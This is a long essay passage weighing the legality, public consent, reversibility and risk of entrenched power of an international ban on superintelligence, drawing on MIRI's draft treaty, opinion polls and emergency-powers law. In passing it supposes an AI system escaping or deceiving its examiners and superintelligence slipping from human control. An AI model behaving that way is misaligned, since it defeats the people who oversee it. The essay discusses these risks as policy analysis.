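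Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data centre could become a target while it is training a model that an army uses in its operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects. Having trained such a model in the past is not enough to make a centre a target. So the law would more readily permit an attack on a centre that is improving an army's target-recognition software than on one that is about to produce a civilian system capable of killing everyone.

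An advocate could call this absurd, and the rules were not written with superintelligence in mind. She might also argue that any government with a superintelligence would use it for war, so its data centre already has a military purpose. That is plausible for a project run by a defence ministry but less convincing for a private laboratory, especially if the coalition fears that nobody will be able to control the system. A published warning like the one described in the MIRI draft could save the people inside, but it wouldn't turn a civilian building into a military objective.

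If the building did qualify, the strike might pass the proportionality test more easily than Iran's attacks. No hospitals or banks rely on a remote site that only trains AI, and the coalition could attack at night after telling the staff to leave.

Even a measure meant to prevent extinction would still have to be suitable, meaning that it must help achieve that aim. Since the Iranian attacks, the UAE has been revising its plans for a major AI data centre and is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities, according to The Times of Israel. Hendrycks and Khoja's case for deterrence by sabotage assumed that such centres are too large and hot to bury easily. If bombing leads owners to bury them anyway, the next dangerous training run will be harder to find and stop.

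## Whose consent is needed, and how could it be shown?

A government could choose a measure that does far more good than harm and still impose it on people who had no say. This old complaint is unusually hard to answer for a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would have to apply everywhere to work, and no institution lets everybody vote.

Suppose the United States and China ratify MIRI's draft treaty and announce that its limits apply to everyone on Earth. Brazil and Nigeria have not joined. An engineer in São Paulo owns 40 H100 chips, more than twice the number the treaty allows outside monitored sites. A nurse in Lagos has never heard of an H100. Should either woman have had a say, and what would count as having one?

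### Consent by governments

The simplest answer comes from international law, under which states consent to treaties and a government that ratifies one consents for everybody in its territory. By this standard, neither woman has agreed to the ban, because her government hasn't. If Brazil joined next year, its ratification would bind the engineer even if she had marched against it.

In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty before it can be ratified, so a treaty banning dangerous AI would normally need support from both parties. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify, and the Communist Party controls who sits on it. International law gives the two decisions equal weight because it doesn't require a government to be elected. If it did, democracies could not have made arms-control treaties with the Soviet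 Union.

This settles what the two governments owe each other, but not whether the Chinese people have agreed to anything. The political theorist Robert Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that a people that hands power to an outside body still makes its own laws if that body responds to its wishes. Americans could vote out the president who chose their representative on the MIRI draft's Executive Council, but Chinese citizens would have no such vote. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in neither country.

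Advocates can answer that a Chinese researcher didn't vote for China's other laws either, and that a ban without China would leave a country with a leading AI industry free to continue developing it. These are good reasons to negotiate with the Chinese government, but they don't show that Chinese citizens consent to the ban.

### Everyone affected

Goodin's own answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision would affect. Taken literally, it is circular, because who is affected depends on which option wins, so nobody could draw up the list of voters until after the vote. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible agenda would probably affect. That means nearly everybody, so he ends up with a single worldwide electorate voting on everything. He doesn't mind including people with nothing at stake, because he expects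 them to vote at random and so make no difference to the result.

This would be less strange for superintelligence than for a school district because, if the extinction claim is right, the decision affects the nurse as much as any senator. Fung and Gray (2024) discuss a similar case, from a Neal Stephenson novel, in *The All-Affected Principle*. A billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere, which gives some countries milder weather and others worse storms. The countries harmed have no lawful way to influence him, so they send spies and, in one case, soldiers.

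Fung and Gray note that it may be more natural to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. That would be very hard to do here, because nobody can say who has the most at stake without first settling how large the risk is. A ban would take away an engineer's chips, might deprive a cancer patient of a cure, and might save a nurse from being killed. Giving each person one vote avoids having to compare their stakes.

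Goodin concedes that a world electorate may be politically impossible, and that trying to create one might even be wrong while people's sympathies remain so narrow. Fung and Gray mention weaker ways to have a say, including a right to speak before a decision and a duty on officials to review its effects on outsiders. The United States and China could publish their proposed limits, take comments from countries outside the treaty and answer them in public. That would give the nurse a little influence, though much less than a vote would.

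### Everyone coerced

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that people are entitled to a say in a rule because they are coerced under it, not because it affects them, an approach known as the all-subjected principle. He argues that coercion always puts one person under another's will, even if it leaves her many other options, so a state owes a justification to everyone it coerces. In a democracy, these people must actually take part in making the rule. It isn't enough that they would have agreed to it if asked, so even a just law is undemocratic if an autocrat imposes it. Since states use force against foreigners at their borders, Abizadeh concludes that foreigners should have a say in border policy.

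A coalition that threatens to bomb undeclared data centres coerces foreigners at least as plainly as a border guard does. The engineer must give up most of her chips or risk an attack, so on Abizadeh's view she is owed a say. The nurse's claim is less clear, because the threat only stops her from doing something she would never do. Abizadeh thinks border controls coerce foreigners in general, but *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* disputes this. If his critics are right, his principle would give a voice to chip owners and AI researchers, who have the most to lose from a ban, but not to the nurse, whose life may depend on it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest a way to avoid this result by treating the people subject to a rule as one group among all those it affects.

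"Subjected" can also mean two things. Andrić (2020) distinguishes being legally bound by a rule from being coerced. People inside a member state are usually both, but the engineer in São Paulo is only coerced, because the treaty doesn't legally bind Brazil. On the legal reading, she has no claim to take part, although she faces the same missiles as an engineer in Shanghai. It seems backwards that the coalition would owe her less because it had no legal authority over her.

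The political theorist David Miller defends closed borders by distinguishing coercion from prevention. He argues that a state does not owe outsiders a vote when it only closes off one option, such as moving to that country. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, defends the original argument against him. If Miller is right, refusing to sell chips to Brazil would need much less justification than destroying chips that Brazilians already own. A coalition that can't hold a world vote would then have a reason to rely on export controls as far as it can.

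### Nobody agreed to the risk either

Supporters of a ban can argue that building the AI also requires public consent. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive task, a lower bar than superintelligence. They argue that building AGI is a choice, and that a few people at a few companies are making it for everyone, which they call "self-evidently undemocratic". They want a democratic decision on whether to build AGI at all, as well as on the rules for building it. They don't think it is enough for companies to ask the public for advice, because the companies still decide which questions to ask. The Future of Life Institute made the same complaint when it announced a petition for a ban, saying that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent".

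According to this argument from symmetry, having no ban needs as much justification as having one. The nurse agreed to neither the ban nor the training run. Governments must either allow the run or stop it, and if everybody had a veto, somebody would block each option, so consent has to mean a share in the decision rather than a veto.

Opponents reply that imposing a risk and coercing people are different wrongs. A company that trains a dangerous system doesn't order the nurse to do anything. In Abizadeh's terms, a threat subjects her to somebody else's will, while a hazard may only reduce her options. People also impose small risks on one another all the time, and hardly anyone thinks a pilot should ask villagers for permission before flying over them.

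This reply shows that the two wrongs differ, but it doesn't show that imposing a risk is the lesser wrong. Abizadeh takes from Joseph Raz the idea that a self-directed life also requires working mental capacities and an adequate range of options, and death removes both. Villagers can accept the pilot's flights partly because an airline would have to pay for a crash, but after human extinction nobody would be left to compensate.

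Permission also depends on coercion. The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued in 1923 that property rests on force, since the police will remove anyone who ignores the owner's wishes. The law that lets a training run go ahead therefore coerces people who try to stop it, as the Stop AI blockaders found. Unlike Americans, the nurse in Lagos can't vote to change that law.

The symmetry argument is right that allowing development needs a defence, but the lack of consent to development doesn't mean that people consent to a ban. To show that they do, somebody would have to find out what they want.

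### What pollsters have asked

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The petition calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep control of it, and until the work has "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. A petition can't show how common a view is, because only people who agree with it sign.

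The institute also published a survey of 2,000 US adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette carried out from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which said that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Under current conditions, 64% were against developing it, made up of 30% who said nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it could be made safe and controllable. Another 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says only 5% support the status quo, but that counts only the people who chose "as quickly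 as possible".

Some answers supported opposing policies. Two-thirds of respondents called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop it. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some of them must have supported both, as people often do when asked about incompatible policies separately.

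Other pollsters asked about milder measures or more general feelings. They include the advocacy group Demand Progress (*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025), the polling organisations Gallup and Pew, the British campaign group ControlAI, and Anthropic (2026), which has an obvious interest in the subject.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
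| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law ban AI smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | About 3,100 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it fast with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop fast |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
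| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Could AI be dangerous in the next few years, for instance by developing weapons or blackmailing users? | 63% yes, 17% no |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Nearly 52,000 Americans | What do you fear about AI? | 64% job losses, 56% dependence on AI for thinking |

Demand Progress made it easy to answer "yes" by listing frightening examples and asking only whether such things could happen. Answers are more mixed without that kind of prompt. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that they saw both risks and benefits in AI.

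Two polls from 2023 allow a more direct comparison of wording. YouGov asked Americans about a pause on some kinds of AI research, and between 58% and 61% supported it, depending on the version. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause. Another team closely followed YouGov's question but said only that "some" leaders had signed, and added a sentence giving the opposing view of other leaders. It found 51% support. The added sentence probably explains some of the gap, though the two samples may also have differed.

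Mentioning a drawback doesn't always reduce support. Gallup's respondents backed safety rules by a large margin even though they were told that AI might develop more slowly. But slower development is a vague drawback, and people might answer differently if it meant falling behind China. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, most Americans care about staying ahead.

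Neither the published findings of the Future of Life Institute's survey nor the questions in the table cover sanctions, airstrikes or the risk of war. Someone who wants a safety check before a company builds superintelligence may or may not want her government to bomb a foreign laboratory that skips it. To find out, a pollster would have to describe the strike, the likely deaths and the chance of retaliation. Until a poll does that, the 64% is evidence that people support a rule, but not that they support every way of enforcing it.

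Opinion outside the United States matters even more for a worldwide ban. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the first half of 2025, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, with figures ranging from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy and the United States. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The low trust in the United States and China is a problem for a treaty run by those two countries.

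China was not one of the 25 countries. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and respondents may have been careful about criticising a technology their government promotes.

### What would count as "strong public buy-in"?

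The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't define public buy-in, and requires it only for lifting the ban, not for imposing it. If the public split evenly, a ban already in force would stay, even if a majority had never supported it. Anyone who takes the symmetry argument seriously should want a public decision both on imposing the ban and on lifting it.

thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, records several objections. One reader doubted that any technology had ever met the two conditions, from fire to mobile phones. That may be true, but nobody seriously thought mobile phones would kill everyone. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that enforcing the Statement would take a global organisation with almost unlimited power. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered that people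 rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice. Tegmark is right that people can agree on a goal first, but they would still need to approve the means of enforcement later, and Ball's worry is about the means.

Public support can also come from advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalled hearing colleagues say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that people would let them build it. A poll taken just after a successful campaign by either side would be weak evidence that people had thought the issue through and agreed.

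The most obvious alternative to a poll is a vote in the legislature. Legislators can hear experts, change the details and lose their seats if voters dislike the result. Goodin notes that democracies often require more than a simple majority for big decisions, such as changing a constitution, and "strong" buy-in could mean something similar. But a vote in Congress gives the nurse in Lagos no say. The UN General Assembly includes Nigeria, but it gives India, with over 1.4 billion people, the same single vote as Tuvalu, with about 10,000.

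A referendum lets citizens decide directly. In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops, against their government's advice. Voting for a specific, time-limited rule shows consent much more clearly than telling a pollster that one feels concerned. But most voters have little time to study a technical question, and campaigns can mislead them.

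Citizens' assemblies try to solve that problem. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the population, then give them time to hear evidence and argue. In 2016 Ireland set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, which spent five weekends on abortion and recommended a more liberal law. That advice could not become law without a referendum, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

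In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a similar forum on AI chatbots for Meta, the owner of Facebook. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and met online. They read briefing papers, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Majorities accepted chatbots that act like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. Participants also became somewhat more positive about AI.

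The forum showed that people in several countries can discuss AI in an organised way, but Meta had chosen the subject. Participants discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build far more powerful systems. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* proposes that an independent institution, not a company or a government, should convene an assembly on the basic limits for AI. Its members could come from all over the world. In 2021 organisers picked 100 people by lottery from across the globe to discuss climate change, although no government had to follow their advice. An assembly on superintelligence could debate both the airstrikes and the ban, and vote on each.

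### Who defines the danger?

The people who write an assembly's briefing papers strongly influence what it decides, and most would probably come from the small field that studies existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise this field in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that one school of thought dominates it. That school measures a catastrophe by how much future value humanity would lose, so a world in which people survive but never achieve much could count as a catastrophe. It draws on utilitarianism, hopes of enhancing human beings through technology, and the view that the far future matters enormously.

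Cremer and Kemp object that most people don't share these values, and that this approach suits elites who are adding to the risk. Much of the money also comes from a few donors. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of approaches and more democratic deliberation.

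The paper drew several replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter saw nothing wrong with people who care most about the far future focusing on it while others focus on other causes. Another feared that if the public had to approve each grant, nobody could fund neglected problems or take risks on unlikely ideas. A third thought the critics' preferred ethical views were no more democratic than utilitarianism. But one reader who sympathised with Cremer and Kemp argued that decisions about existential risks need more public input than ordinary charity does, because those risks affect all of humanity.

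The replies defend research well. A small group may study whatever it likes and spend willing donors' money on it, but a ban would force other people to obey, so its advocates need more than a right to their own opinions. The polls give those advocates some support, since the wish to hold back superhuman AI clearly extends far beyond one school of philosophers. They also support Cremer and Kemp to some extent, because the public's priorities look different from that school's. In March 2025 YouGov found that 37% of Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race, while 74% were concerned about technology companies gaining too much power. If the public set the agenda, it might choose to break up the companies first.

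Some philosophers question whether the choice should be democratic at all. They start from John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. Such people would very much want to avoid extinction. Nobody knows which political system does that best, so the philosophers conclude that people in this position would not insist on democracy. But that uncertainty is also a reason not to give up democracy, because an unelected government might just as easily increase the risk.

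### People who don't exist yet

Advocates and opponents of a ban can both claim to speak for future generations, who can't contradict either side. Goodin thinks democracies must protect these people's interests even though they can't vote. Parents can speak for young children because they know and love them, but nobody can care that way about all their distant descendants. If everyone has two children, each person will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, about 300 years later. (Goodin gives the figure as 256, which understates his point.) He suggests passing laws that set out duties to the future, and perhaps appointing a commissioner who can complain when the state breaks them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies but can't overrule them.

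Goodin holds that these interests also limit what a majority today may decide, so even an overwhelming vote for or against a ban would not be enough by itself. In his view, each generation must be free to make its own laws. Extinction would end that freedom, and a ban that later generations could not repeal would reduce it.

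## Can a ban be made reversible?

Goodin wants later generations to be free to lift a ban. A legislature can repeal almost any law, but repeal would not undo everything the ban had done. The institutions that governments had built to enforce it might survive, and some of the harm people had suffered under it would be permanent.

The measures proposed against superintelligence differ a great deal in this respect:

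| Measure | How to undo it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on training compute | Officials raise the number | Years of missed discoveries |
| A registry of AI chips | A new law closes it | Copies of the records, and staff trained to use them |
| Destroying chip factories | Companies rebuild them, perhaps over a decade or more | The lost output and a scattered workforce |
| A death in an airstrike | Nobody can | The death |

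Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade to rebuild its AI infrastructure if the coalition scrapped existing chips and the industry that makes them. They see this delay as an advantage because it would give other states plenty of time to stop a country that broke the ban. The MIRI draft still lets factories keep running and lets owners use their chips under supervision, because its drafters doubted that the extra safety outweighed the drawbacks. A measure that is hard to undo is often also hard to evade, so a coalition that wants a reversible ban has to accept some extra risk of cheating.

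### The asymmetry argument

Advocates of a ban argue that when experts disagree, a ban is the safer error because it can be reversed. If it turns out to be unnecessary, governments can lift it and the world gets superintelligence a few decades late, whereas nobody will be left to correct the mistake if superintelligence kills everyone. Scher and colleagues reason similarly about how long a halt should last. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they prefer a treaty that can last for decades and that leaders can end early.

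Opponents answer that delay also does irreversible harm. Nick Bostrom told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock" and that every path to a really great future must eventually pass through it. The magazine lists longer lives and cures for diseases among the possible benefits. If a ban stops superintelligence from curing a disease in 2035, lifting the ban later cannot undo the deaths that the cure would have prevented.

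The size of this loss depends on guesses. Suppose again that superintelligence would prevent half of the world's 60 million deaths a year, so that each year of delay means 30 million deaths that could have been prevented. If a ban removed a 10% chance of extinction, it would save an expected 820 million of the people now alive, and the deaths from delay would cancel that benefit after about 27 years. This would take less than three years if the ban removed a 1% chance, and more than a century if it removed a 50% chance. On these assumptions, a halt of several decades is hard to defend to someone who accepts the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey and cares only about lives lost in the near future.

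Counting future generations reverses the result. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the delay would take up very little of a very long future. But he also classes permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, since humanity would never achieve what it could have. Most people would surely prefer stagnation to death. Still, the asymmetry argument depends on somebody being able and willing to lift the ban, and a government might keep the ban because it had grown to like the powers that came with it.

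### Would a ban entrench authoritarian rule?

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of their treaty, such as centralised AI infrastructure, monitored training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they think the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarianism. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and little would stop them from making their rule permanent. A ban would give the world time to build better institutions first. They suggest that shared control by several countries could also limit abuse under the ban.

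Yudkowsky and Soares are less worried. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and argue that one more ban will not bring totalitarianism, just as nuclear arms treaties did not.

A critic in New Humanist argues that "panics fade, but laws linger". In a future panic, the critic warns, AI experts could dismiss public debate, judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries, on the grounds that nobody can appeal against extinction. In 2024 a group of researchers described how governments might monitor the computing power used to train advanced AI. Peter Thiel, who has invested in several AI companies, called their work a blueprint for totalitarianism. The critic thinks he exaggerated, but notes that the researchers themselves warned that such a system could "entrench authoritarian regimes".

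MIRI's comparison with the present course is less useful than it looks. A handful of people could rule the world through a superintelligence only if it obeyed them, and MIRI believes nobody knows how to build one that would. If MIRI is right, the present course leads to extinction, and the danger of dictatorship hardly matters. The comparison should be more persuasive to people who expect engineers to solve the control problem, but they could also choose something milder than a ban, such as licences that put any powerful system under public oversight.

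The comparison with nuclear treaties has a different weakness. Inspectors monitor about 700 declared nuclear facilities, and ordinary households have nothing for them to inspect. A ban on superintelligence could interfere as little with daily life only if dangerous AI continued to need thousands of specialised chips.

### A limit that has to keep falling

That condition will not hold if research continues. At the threefold yearly fall in required computation that Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>*t*</sup> operations would, after *t* years, produce a system as able as 10<sup>24</sup> operations produce today. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the limit would have to fall to 10<sup>22</sup> when 3<sup>*t*</sup> = 100:

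*t* = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

The number of chips that people may keep outside monitored sites would have to shrink at the same rate:

| Years from now | Limit on a training run (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.6 |
| 4.2 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.16 |

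After about two and a half years, a single H100 in somebody's office would break the rule. After 4.2 years, the allowance would be roughly the power of a high-end gaming graphics card. The draft's reporting threshold, now 10<sup>22</sup> operations, would have fallen to 10<sup>20</sup>, which one H100 running at full speed can reach in little more than a day.

These dates are rough. Ho and colleagues estimated that the required computation halves every 5 to 14 months, so a hundredfold drop could take less than three years or nearly eight. Progress also comes in jumps. They estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of average progress. Governments might get little warning of the next jump.

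MIRI wants to restrict research as well as computation because, if algorithms keep improving, a ban that began with a few large data centres must gradually extend to home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and say it would be morally undesirable to try. If research stops, the limit on computation can stay at 10<sup>24</sup> and the enforcement agencies can stay fairly small, which makes them easier to close later.

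The research ban has its own problems with reversibility, however. A government can lift it overnight, but by then researchers may have found other careers and a generation of students will have studied something else. Lifting it for a trial period is also risky, because people will still know the published methods after the trial ends. If governments allowed a year of research and then reinstated the ban, the old limit on computation would permit systems that had previously needed three times as much.

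Lifting the whole ban could be even harder to reverse. Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive measures. Companies might also have far more hardware when the ban ended than when it began, because chip production would have continued in the meantime. A sudden repeal could then let them make years' worth of advances in months.

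### How long emergency powers last

The long record of emergency powers in the United States can be used to test the claim that such powers outlast the fear behind them. The journalist Becky Little recounts that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in force, the oldest of which was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports that new emergencies now expire after a year by default.

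The president can renew them, though, and usually does. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list updated to June 2026, begins with the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Presidents have renewed it for 46 years. It is one of twelve on the list that were more than twenty years old and still in effect. Another Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

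Some emergencies did end. George W. Bush declared one after Hurricane Katrina and revoked it within two months. The COVID-19 emergency lasted three years, until Congress ended it in April 2023.

The main weakness of the 1976 Act is that it makes an emergency much easier to continue than to stop. The president can continue one just by publishing a notice. To end one, Congress has to pass a resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. But presidents have used most of the long-running emergencies to impose sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, and Americans can live under dozens of them without noticing. These emergencies show that yearly renewal is a weak check, but they aren't evidence that emergency powers usually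 lead to tyranny.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. At least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examined how quickly civil liberties recovered after 850 emergencies. It found that a fair share of countries returned to their earlier level very rapidly, but others took a long time, and some may never have returned to it in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency.

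Governments also break the rules meant to restrain them. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions, which is a concern for a treaty that gives China one of two seats on its governing council. Unlawful declarations were also more common where a second legislative chamber had to approve them, possibly because governments ignore procedures they find too hard to follow.

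A ban on superintelligence might last longer than most emergency measures because nothing visible would mark the end of the danger. People can see when a flood recedes or an epidemic dies down, but a successful ban would look the same whether it had prevented a catastrophe or there had never been any danger.

### Clauses that force a decision

Constitutions usually specify who can declare an emergency and how, but include much less about how it should end. *Permanent Emergency* calls this the "exit problem". The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

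The MIRI draft treaty has no sunset clause. All members may attend a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council can amend the treaty, and only unanimously. If the United States wanted to end the ban and China didn't, the ban would continue, whereas under a sunset clause the same disagreement would end it. Scher and colleagues chose this rule so that short-term pressure could not weaken the treaty, but it gives members outside the Council no vote on whether the ban should continue.

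Time limits have sometimes worked. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none overstayed the six-month limit until Sulla revived the office without a limit in 82 BC. Modern legislatures often renew temporary measures out of habit. Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948, although its parliament has to vote on it at least once a year. Congress set an expiry date for sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Switzerland's five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops was still in force twenty years after voters approved it, because parliament kept extending it.

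In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to make renewal harder each time. He was writing about terrorist attacks, after which governments may want to detain suspects without the usual evidence. Under his plan, the emergency would end unless the legislature approved it by these margins:

| Period | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature isn't sitting | None |
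| Next two or three months | A simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

Ackerman expected an executive to use the powers more carefully if it would soon need opposition votes. Opposition parties would also hold most seats on the oversight committees and see every document immediately. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, recommends a simpler version for the United States. A declaration would expire within about 20 days unless Congress approved it, and Congress would have to vote for each one-year renewal.

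If Ackerman's rule applied to a ban on superintelligence, 21 of the 100 US senators could end it after about seven months. A legislature divided like the public in the Future of Life Institute's survey, where 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, would let the ban lapse sooner, at the 70% vote. Ackerman might not object, since he designed his rule for threats that frighten a country without endangering its existence. Emergency powers should fade as people calm down after a terrorist attack, but the danger from superintelligence, if it is real, would not shrink just because voters had got used to it.

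Ackerman also did not favour a final date after which an emergency could not be renewed. Poland's constitution sets such a limit, allowing an emergency of 90 days and one extension of 60. He thought that declaring an emergency over by law while it continues encourages officials to act illegally.

His rule would suit the enforcement powers better than the ban. A legislature could pass the ban as an ordinary law, which a later majority could repeal, and apply the rising majorities only to its most intrusive powers, such as compulsory interviews and searches. The ban would become easier to evade if those powers lapsed, but the risk of losing them would give officials a reason to use them sparingly and to keep the opposition informed.

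Treaties can also let individual members leave. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council. North Korea used the clause in 2003, claiming that it had to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest of the period ten years earlier. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Article X also required the members to decide after 25 years whether the treaty should continue, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

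The MIRI draft borrows the phrase about supreme interests, but a country that left the treaty would still be held to the ban in practice, because it would lose its large chip clusters and remain exposed to attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They also mention more drastic options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Such measures make sense if one departure could restart the race, but a country that came to think the ban was a mistake could not act on that view alone.

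### Who would lift the ban?

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong research field with a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
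- a single development project that the whole world can monitor and that proceeds with caution.

They add that leaders might want solutions to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. They leave the details open, and the treaty articles on revision and duration don't include the conditions.

The decision would therefore fall to the Executive Council, where the United States and China would both have reasons unrelated to safety to veto a repeal. A country that expected to lose the AI race once the ban ended could keep it in place indefinitely, even if every alignment researcher thought the conditions for repeal had been met.

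"Consensus" is also hard to define in a field this divided. If a committed minority of experts can prevent a consensus, the ban may never end, but if a simple majority is enough, the ban may end while a large minority still expects a catastrophe. The treaty could reduce this problem by naming a scientific panel in advance and setting the tests a method must pass and the number of members who must be satisfied. The panel should be independent of the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would depend on the ban for their jobs.

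The ban might prevent research that could end it, though the draft leaves some room for that research. Scientists could go on studying existing systems, including many that companies trained above the limit before the ban. The Technical Body could also permit larger runs for safety evaluations, unless the United States or China objected.

But alignment research and capability research overlap. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to align AI with human wishes. People rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. The technique also helped turn language models into useful commercial products such as ChatGPT. Under the ban, an official would have to decide whether a similar idea was a safety method or a forbidden step towards superintelligence, and a cautious official would often refuse to allow it.

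A deeper difficulty follows from MIRI's own view, set out by Scher and colleagues, that much tougher alignment problems will appear only in very advanced systems, when humanity could no longer recover from a failure. If so, years of success with weaker systems would not show that a method works on superintelligence, and the ban forbids building the systems that would provide a better test. Advocates can fairly reply that weaker systems would be no better a test without a ban, and that companies would then move on to superintelligence in a hurry. Even so, research under the ban could not remove all the risk, and whoever lifted the ban would have to accept some.

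The monitored project could spread that risk over several steps. Governments might raise the limit tenfold for that project alone, study the resulting system for two years at a single secure site, and then decide whether to go further. They could turn back after each step, as long as the system had not escaped or deceived its examiners.

The ban might also end before anyone had met the conditions. Scher and colleagues concede that enforcement could fail, and that leaders might then have to weigh the danger of a secret project against that of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

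## Can lawful measures be drastic and fast enough for the claimed stakes?

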